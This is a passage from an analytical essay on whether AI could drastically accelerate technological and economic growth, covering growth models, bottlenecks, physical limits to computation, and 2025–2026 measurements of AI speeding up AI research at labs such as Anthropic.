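The growth of research effort matters much more. The fivefold figure combines a doubling of the computers that run AI with a 2.5-fold gain from better algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the gain from algorithms as if it multiplied the number of researchers by 2.5, which is close to the assumption Tadepalli criticised. If only the extra computers counted, effort would double every year and the decade would bring about 80 years of progress.

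The value of λ also comes from human workforces that grew by a few per cent a year, but MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to a ten-millionfold increase. In a footnote, they discuss a more pessimistic assumption, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, that crowding gets worse as researchers multiply. Growth then rises only with the logarithm of effort and ends the decade at just under 20 per cent a year. The decade would produce about 70 years of normal progress, even if discoveries do not become any harder. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under this assumption.

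### When research effort stops growing

By the end of the decade, productivity in the main version of the model is growing at about 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously. It keeps that pace only if effort goes on multiplying by five every year. Suppose instead that power or chips run short and effort levels off at ten million times its original amount. If g₀ is the growth rate at that moment, the rate t years later is

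g₀ / (1 + βg₀t)

The growth rate halves after 1/(βg₀) years, where g₀ is the initial rate and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make. With β at 2.4, growth of 1.25 per cent a year takes about 33 years to halve. Growth of 50 per cent a year takes 10 months, because fast growth uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

| Years after effort levels off | Growth rate | Productivity (1 when effort levelled off) |
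|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 12.5% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.8% | 2.9 |
| 32.5 | 1.25% | 4.7 |

After 32 years, ten million times the original research effort produces no faster growth than people did at the start, even though civilisation has not collapsed and every machine is still working. If effort kept growing more modestly, growth would settle at a higher rate. For example, productivity would grow by about 9 per cent a year if effort rose by 30 per cent a year.

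Research effort can also shrink. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones showed that in standard models, knowledge and living standards approach a ceiling if the population shrinks steadily. With the values above, productivity would never quite double if people did all the research and their number fell by 1 per cent a year. Growth would halve in about 24 years, when only a fifth of the researchers had gone. Such a decline would hardly be a collapse in its first decades, though after several centuries it would be close to one.

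Machines able to do research would remove this brake, which supports the first claim, but the formula for constant effort applies to them too.

### Why infinite productivity can add so little

The models so far treat thinking as the only input to research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones explain how rapid progress in most activities can still leave total growth slow. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to become a smaller part of the economy, because their products get cheaper and people buy only somewhat more of them. Industries that improve slowly then take up a growing share of spending, so growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

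The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, the σ in Tadepalli's model. If the elasticity is above 1, enough of one input can replace the other altogether. If it is below 1, both are essential. Take two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that each account for half of costs, with an elasticity of one half:

1/output = 0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂

If the second input stays at 1 while the first grows, output approaches 2 and never passes it.

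| First input | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such inputs weak links. They suppose that a third of American output pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. If machines did all of this work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. The gain would be 50 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, 238 per cent at 0.75, and unlimited at 1.

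This calculation assumes that every other worker and machine stays in place. If the people whom machines replaced moved into manual work and did it as well as those already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be closer to 50 per cent. Even that would be a one-off gain, equal to about 4 per cent extra growth a year if it took a decade.

### What would still be slow

Even if machines could do all cognitive work, drug trials would still take years, and some experiments couldn't start until others had finished. Laboratories would need equipment, and factories and power stations would take time to build. Officials would also have to give permission. In 2020 the American regulator's advisory committee met almost a month after Pfizer and BioNTech announced the results of their covid vaccine trial, possibly in part because the law requires 15 days' public notice.

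Demand is another limit, since people will not eat twice as much food if its price halves. Nordhaus (2017) tested this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* using American consumer spending since 1929. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. Spending shares changed little, so the effect slowed total consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

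MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant thinking would ease these limits. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing the most informative experiments, and could extract more from existing data. Simulations could replace some laboratory work. People directed by AI could run more experiments in parallel, and robots could later replace them. Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could also advance fast enough to raise the average rate of progress.

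The argument from averages assumes, without showing it, that progress in one field can make up for a lack of it in another, so that slow fields hardly matter. But they matter a great deal if, for example, a new medicine needs a proof, a molecule and a trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse test a version of their model in which thinking makes up 70 per cent of research effort and physical inputs 30 per cent, but they set the elasticity of substitution to 1, so enough thinking can overcome any shortage of equipment. Their inputs give very different results under a lower elasticity. In this table, thinking grows fivefold every year and physical inputs do not grow.

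| How thinking combines with physical inputs | Years of normal progress in the decade |
|---|---|
| Only thinking counts | 280 |
| Elasticity of 1 | 170 |
| Elasticity of one half | At most 18 |

Nobody has measured this elasticity for research done by machines. Depending on its value, the decade would bring centuries' worth of progress or less than twenty years' worth.

Robots could make the higher figures possible by multiplying the physical inputs to research. At an elasticity of one half, even with unlimited thinking, laboratories and equipment would have to grow by about 90 per cent a year to produce a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think automated industry could double its output every few years or even every few months. Doubling every few months would be more than enough, but if laboratories and equipment doubled every three years, the decade would bring about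 36 years of progress.

### When machines can also make more machines

Aghion and colleagues show that growth depends heavily on which tasks machines take over. In the first two rows below, every research task is essential and good ideas become harder to find.

| What machines do | What happens to the growth rate |
|---|---|
| A fixed share of research tasks | Rises, then returns to its old level |
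| Each year, a constant fraction of the research tasks still left to people | Settles at a higher rate |
| All production of goods, while technology improves steadily | Keeps rising, with output finite at every date |
| All research, if β is below 1 | Rises until output becomes infinite |

In the second case, automation can keep growth high without ever being complete. A constant number of researchers work on a shrinking set of tasks, so each task gets more of them. If machines take over 5 per cent of the remaining tasks every year and the elasticity is one half, the effect is the same as if the research workforce grew by 10 per cent a year. With β at 2.4 and λ at 1, technology would grow by about 4 per cent a year.

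The last case needs a β below 1, but MacAskill and Moorhouse use 2.4. At 2.4, the same equations give a growth rate that gradually falls as long as a fixed number of people must still make the goods. Machines would do all the research, but savings from human-made output would limit the number of machines.

That limit disappears if machines can also make the goods, including more machines. Their number then grows at a percentage rate that depends on their productivity. More machines can do more research, which raises their productivity and therefore the growth rate. A high β slows this loop but can't stop it, because research effort now grows at least exponentially. In the equations, growth accelerates without limit for any β.

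*Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth, about ten times faster than today's, once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. It also finds that regulation could prevent an increase of that size by limiting the development or use of AI, so the collapse of civilisation is not the only thing that could hold growth back.

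Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates this loop with settings that users can change. Investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software. These raise effective computing power, which determines the share of tasks that AI can do, and the extra output pays for further investment. Chip factories and other capital cost more to build quickly than slowly. Users can also set limits on energy and efficiency, and add an input in fixed supply, such as land.

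Growth in *GATE* can speed up while AI takes over more tasks, but what happens afterwards depends on the model's settings. Once AI does every task and chips and programs can improve no further, the economy can grow only by building more machines. Growth is then steady if every input can be scaled up, and slows if one can't. The model is less informative about technology in general, because it leaves out all productivity growth that does not come from AI. It also assumes a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit and, unless users switch on uncertainty, can foresee what AI will do. Real investors lack this coordination and foresight, so they would probably invest more slowly.

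### The last human tasks

Jones and Tonetti studied the stage between these extremes, in which machines gradually take over both production and research. They fitted two versions of their model to historical US data, one in which machines improve at the rate seen in business generally and one in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Their March 2026 draft gives these results for growth in income per person.

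| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later on | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero | Climbs very slowly towards 19% | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If 3 per cent of tasks always need people | Falls back to a low rate | Falls back to a low rate |

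If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes in both versions. If some tasks always need people, the automated tasks become so cheap that they hardly matter, and growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that this rate is 0.5 per cent a year. Their examples of tasks that always need people include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

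The 19 per cent figure assumes that the population grows by 1 per cent a year for ever. Long-run growth in the model is proportional to population growth, so if population growth halved, economic growth would settle at 9.5 per cent. If the population stopped growing, as the UN expects the world's to do in the 2080s, growth in this version would fall back too. The computer version's weakness is that it starts with growth about twice as fast as the American economy has achieved, so it describes what might follow a rise in growth that has not yet appeared in the data.

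The historical fit is also shaky, because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over, a measurement they call "heroic". On these estimates, machines in business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum would be 0.1 percentage points.

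Some critics think the model underestimates the speed-up. In a July 2026 blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor reports that the model's fastest scenario had by then been raised to 13 per cent growth in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent, largely because they think automation will come sooner than the model allows. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each camp takes weak links.

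In an earlier essay, Coey (2025) points out that total output can grow slowly while large parts of the economy change radically. If machines could cure every disease and build a house in a day, but people still wanted human teachers, nurses and footballers, spending would shift towards those jobs. Output would then grow slowly even if every machine kept improving rapidly. Weak links can therefore hold down economists' usual proxy for technological change without slowing technology itself. They slow technology directly only when they hold up research, as trials and a lack of laboratories do.

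Weak links also affect the chance of a collapse. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they delay the large gains from AI but may make some dangers arrive sooner. Growth won't speed up much until machines strengthen nearly every link, but someone could do harm by breaking just one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus worked out what signs an approaching explosion in growth should, in principle, leave in economic statistics. In his model, the outcome depends on how readily information technology can replace other inputs, measured by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, improvements in computers eventually stop adding to growth. If it is above 1, computers account for a growing share of production and growth accelerates. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10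 per cent a year, growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years.

He defined a singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year and looked for signs of one in American data up to about 2015.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | Unclear, since estimates of the elasticity are close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, but it would reach the critical level only around 2100 |
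| Is capital growing ever faster than output? | No, the ratio has fallen slowly |
| Is information technology a rising share of capital? | Yes, but the critical level is more than a century away |
| Is poor measurement hiding rapid growth? | No broad sign of it |

In Nordhaus's third test, the critical level for capital's share of income is 80 per cent, where growth in his simulation passes 20 per cent a year. That share had risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

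His data end before language models became useful, so the tests describe the economy just before AI began to affect it. Repeating them would be easy, but a negative result would be less reassuring than it seems. The slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model has three possible futures that are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. Growth eventually explodes in one, climbs towards 19 per cent in another and falls back to almost nothing in the third.

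## Physical limits to technological growth

In equations where machines build more machines, output grows until something outside the equations stops it. Physical limits must eventually stop it, and physicists have quantified several of them for computing, which the machines would need in order to think.

### The least energy a computation needs

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

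E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can pay for some 3 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, assumes that one arithmetical operation on two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, mainly because two numbers go in and only one comes out. That gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips manage about 10^13, so there is room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement.

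Chips of the present kind will probably never get close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the silicon technology in nearly all processors. A transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times Landauer's limit to hold a bit reliably, and even a simple multiplication switches at least 30 transistors. The chip also has to charge the wires between them, which probably takes more energy than the switching. Their central estimate is that CMOS chips could become 207 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way.

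Graphics processors have doubled their energy efficiency about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take 21 years and a three-million-fold gain would take 58 years. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) predicted that processors would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years, but it assumed that efficiency doubled every 1.57 years. Progress had already slowed after 2000, according to figures that Ho and colleagues cite.

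Energy also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. If the chips were free, computing would become 11 times cheaper, and a 207-fold gain in energy efficiency would bring the total to about 2,300 times. After that, the price could fall further only if electricity became cheaper or something replaced CMOS. This remaining gain is small compared with the seven-trillion-fold fall in the cost of computing before 2006.

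### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate turns two bits into one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, any of three pairs of inputs could have produced it, so information is lost. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1, so anyone who knows the output also knows the input.

Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can perform any computation using only reversible steps, such as the NOT operation. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. In principle, such a machine has no minimum energy per operation.

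Real machines make errors, however, and erasing them takes at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. Reversible circuits also save the most energy when they run slowly. Engineers have built some that waste much less energy than ordinary circuits, but Ho and colleagues consider the approach very hard to implement in digital CMOS chips and leave it out of their estimate. Landauer's limit therefore applies strictly to ordinary computers but constrains computers in general much less.

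### The fastest possible kilogram

Reversible computers would still face a limit on speed. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that uses its entire mass as energy for computation. Setting E = mc² gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

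A computer that reached Lloyd's upper bound on speed would be impractical, because its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about as much power as the Sun emits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the bound a thousand times lower for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing. Lloyd's more useful figure is for a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10^40 operations a second.

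An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, it performs about 1.5 × 10^19 elementary operations a second. It weighs very roughly a kilogram with its board and cooling. The ultimate laptop would be more than 10^31 times as fast, and the ordinary-matter computer nearly 10^21 times as fast.

Ordinary logic could not close that second gap. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, a one-kilogram machine would need more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The machine would have to be almost perfectly reversible, and nobody knows how to build such a machine.

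### Heat on Earth

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts, while Earth absorbs about 122,000 trillion watts of sunlight. The table assumes that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, the rate in a calculation that Karnofsky cites in *This Can't Go On*. The table also treats Earth as a simple radiating body and excludes every other cause of warming.

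| Years from now | Energy use (today = 1) | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1 °C |
| 200 | 94 | 1.5% | 1 °C |
| 300 | 920 | 15% | 10 °C |
| 400 | 8,900 | 146% | 73 °C |

Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the planet anyway. Forethought estimates that they could raise energy supply about 3,000-fold. Further growth would require getting more out of each joule or moving the machines into space.

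An 8,900-fold increase is about 13 doublings. If machines building machines doubled energy use every year, energy use would reach the level in the last row of the table in about 13 years rather than four centuries. Of the physical limits, this one seems the most likely to matter within a few decades of human-level machine intelligence.

### Growth by spreading out

The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as even those panels could capture. Beyond the solar system, growth depends on travel. Sandberg noted that the volume a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time. If it spreads at a constant speed through evenly spaced stars, its resources after t years grow at a rate of 3/t a year, which is 3 per cent after a century, 1 per cent after 300 years and 0.3 per cent after a thousand. Faster ships would reach more stars but would not raise the percentage rate. The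 real figures would be lower still, because the galaxy is a fairly thin disc. Once the expansion fills the disc's thickness, it can continue only sideways, and the rate drops towards 2/t.

One per cent growth would still add an enormous amount to a civilisation that had reached several hundred thousand stars. The civilisation could also grow by finding better ways to use each star. But if it ran out of such improvements, its growth rate would fall below today's while it was still colonising the galaxy, so growth could slow without a collapse.

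### Eight thousand years of 2 per cent

Robin Hanson asked whether even ordinary growth could last. He notes, in a passage from *Limits to growth* (Hanson, 2009) quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, that the world economy doubles about every 15 years. Ten thousand years of that would multiply it by 10^200, while the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Karnofsky makes the same argument with slower growth of 2 per cent a year. After 8,200 years, output would be 3 × 10^70 times today's, or several present-day world economies for every atom in the galaxy. Nobody could have travelled much beyond the galaxy by then.

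The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter". He saw no reason why a shortage of atoms should stop growth inside simulations if people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones.

In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky grants this and calculates how long growth could last even so. He supposes that one second of bliss could be worth as much as a year of world output, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. By his reckoning, 2 per cent growth would require that much value after 9,150 years, and 20 billion times more only 1,200 years later. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this moves the first date by little more than a century.) He concedes that the calculation does not prove endless growth impossible.

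A stricter proof would need a known maximum, and there isn't one. In a 2009 objection to Hanson, quoted in a comment on the forum version of *This Can't Go On*, Ord pointed out that physicists conjecture that any region of space has finitely many distinguishable states, so one must be the most valuable, but that this does not tell anyone how valuable it is. Atoms may also be the wrong unit. A kilogram contains about 10^25 nuclei, but by Lloyd's calculation it could in theory store 10^31 bits. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, still conclude that value has a finite limit unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways, though they put it far above the limit on economic growth.

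Caplan's reply supports continued economic growth better than it supports continued technological change. People could keep finding new simulated worlds more and more valuable even if no one invented a new technique. Technological change could continue only if people or machines still had new things to learn to do.

### Faster growth, nearer ceiling

Eight thousand years is too far away to affect anyone's plans, but faster growth would reach the limit sooner, because the limit is on the total amount of growth. If a 10^20-fold improvement is left, that is about 66 doublings, however long each one takes.

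Forethought estimated how much further AI's effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) could grow. The table also shows how long growth at a steady pace would take to use up each amount.

| What improves | Room left | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 10^12 | 80 years | 40 years | 3.3 years |
| Software and chip technology | 10^18 | 120 years | 60 years | 5 years |
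| (Illustration) | 10^20 | 133 years | 66 years | 5.5 years |
| Both, plus more chips, using energy on Earth | 10^23 | 153 years | 76 years | 6.4 years |
| The same, using all the Sun's energy | 10^32 | 213 years | 106 years | 8.9 years |

The software figure is the least certain because it comes from a comparison with the brain rather than a physical law. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. If a future AI model needed 10^29 to learn as much, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than a brain's. Forethought adds another four to ten powers of ten, arguing that the brain and its education are themselves far from the best possible. An error in the estimate matters less than its size suggests, because even if the estimate is a thousand times too low, the true ceiling is only ten doublings further away. Those doublings would take ten years at one a year,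 or ten months at one a month.

Acceleration shortens the time further. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the 10^20-fold improvement runs out after ten years instead of 66. If no doubling can take less than a month, in line with Ord's argument for a minimum generation time, it runs out after a little under 13 years.

These dates assume that growth continues at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, but the rising difficulty of research could slow it much earlier. Factories and power stations are also unlikely to double every month, so the final column is most relevant to software.

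### Which ceiling comes first

Technologies often stop improving well before they reach the limits set by physics, as CMOS chips probably will. A new kind of hardware or algorithm could then restart growth, but it might take decades to arrive, and progress would slow in the meantime.

Some technologies are already at or near their physical limits. As *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* points out, signals have crossed the Earth at or near the speed of light for many decades, and that improvement can't be repeated. The best gas-fired power stations turn more than 60 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so their efficiency can't double again. Computing has far more room to improve than most technologies, and the 10^20 in the example would be far too high for engines or lamps.

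Inventions might also not increase in proportion to computing power, because research could run out of new examples of what Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture calls important basic capabilities. Nobody knows how many of these there are. They might run out while chips were still improving, or there might be so many that energy and materials ran short first.

Taken literally, the claim that only collapse could slow technological change is almost certainly false, because a thriving civilisation could reach the physical limits of technology. A defender could instead claim that nothing except collapse would slow progress until technology came close to those limits. Knowing the physical limits isn't enough to judge this narrower claim, because other constraints could slow progress much earlier.

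Physics also does not rule out several decades of acceleration after human-level machines arrive. If technology improved by 2 per cent a year at first and that rate doubled every decade, a 10^20-fold improvement would take 73 years. Even a 10^70-fold improvement would take only 91 years.

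## Measurements of AI in research and in the economy, 2025 and 2026

The laws of physics allow decades of accelerating technology, and by 2026 researchers were trying to measure whether an acceleration had begun. The AI systems they studied still depended on people for much of their work. The results therefore describe the period before human-level machine intelligence or, some people argue, an early stage of it, and are only weak evidence of what would follow.

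### The length of task AI can finish

METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve predicts it would succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes, though the model itself might take much less time to do a task of that length.

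In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks. The doubling time depends on which models the trend includes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The three rows show that horizons have not always doubled at the same pace and that growth sped up. It is less clear that growth kept speeding up, because the last row is based on the fewest models and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives a longer doubling time than that row, about four months.

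A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for most work. In the 2025 paper, the horizon for 80 per cent success was about a fifth as long, and models did worse on messier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that AI ability varies greatly by type of task, so a trend in software may not hold elsewhere.

By the spring of 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers anything above that unreliable. A model that completes three-quarters of the tasks that take people 12 hours would have a 50 per cent horizon of about 43 hours if its success fell with task length as in the 2025 paper. If success fell more steeply, so that the 80 per cent horizon was two-fifths of the 50 per cent one, the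 50 per cent horizon would be about 25 hours. METR had too few longer tasks to tell which was right.

In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

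Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. This is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If AI keeps improving much faster at problems with checkable answers, choosing research directions and similar work will become a bottleneck.

### One score from many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of tests into a single score, so it depends less on any one of them. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. As with chess ratings, a steady gain in points is like steady exponential growth, so progress is accelerating only if the number of points gained each year rises.

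Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Progress had sped up on the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests, but not on the fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools.

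The best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Several upward-bending curves fit almost as well on some measures, so the report does not rule out continued acceleration. With data up to September 2026, however, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year.

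The index shows one large rise in its growth rate, followed by two years of steady growth. The rise coincided with a new method of training and running models, and AI was still doing little research by itself at the time, so the rise is poor evidence for a feedback loop.

A later score may indicate faster progress. A Globaia dashboard gives 174 points for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. That is 24 more than GPT-5 scored 15 months earlier, or about 19 points a year. But Epoch recalculated the index in between, and GPT-4's score dropped from 126 to 122. If the new scale widens every gap by the same proportion as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the old trend of 14 points a year becomes about 16 or 17. The difference from 19 is small and depends on a single model.

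High scores do not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index.

### AI research inside the companies

Claude now writes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, and human review has become the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By Anthropic's count, each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, especially when review limits how fast work gets done.

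In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Even if the part that Claude led took no time and nothing else changed, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast.

That month, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. According to Help Net Security, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

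An outside test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have appeared since, but the failure fits METR's finding that judgement lags behind technical skill. Anthropic has some contrary evidence. When it compared decisions about what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

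The writer Ramez Naam uses records of real work to question METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he reports that the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time inside the company grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. These tasks are messier than METR's and so closer to the work that matters. But the figures also depend on which tasks employees give the systems. If employees give better models harder tasks of the same length, the figures will understate the models' improvement.

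### Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace

Having AI do more of the development work does not necessarily make the next system arrive sooner. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in a private version was just below two. In September the company still found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. Its published estimates then rose quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in that for Haiku 5.5.

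The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed staff and saw test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their main evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, on which scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8).

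METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, a figure METR considered very uncertain. On these numbers, AI alone made progress about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast, and other changes caused the rest of the acceleration. METR's result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's September finding that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress.

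There are good reasons to be cautious about the result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's alternative estimates, which range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

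Employees' own estimates are much higher. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even a programmer who worked 12 times as fast would have to wait for experiments to finish.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a randomised pilot that did not rely on people's impressions. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that adapts an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The gain in ordinary research is probably smaller, because the task had a clear score and required little of the judgement that models lack.

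These results support a limited version of the first claim, since AI below human level already seems to speed up AI research at one leading company. But the evidence covers only about a year and does not show whether the rate will keep rising.

### Whether the feedback could sustain itself

A company can double its pace without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid for reasons other than self-amplification, and self-amplifying growth can begin before any acceleration is visible. The feedback sustains itself only if it meets a version of the earlier condition that r be above 1.

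Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how much more productive research must become with each point on Epoch's index for acceleration to sustain itself. The reasoning has three steps:

1. AI software became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled. To keep up the same pace, then, effort has to double each time efficiency doubles.
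2. Doubling the efficiency of software adds about 4.5 points to the index, assuming that it helps as much as doubling the computing power used for training.
3. If the number of people and chips stays fixed, those 4.5 points must therefore make research about twice as productive.

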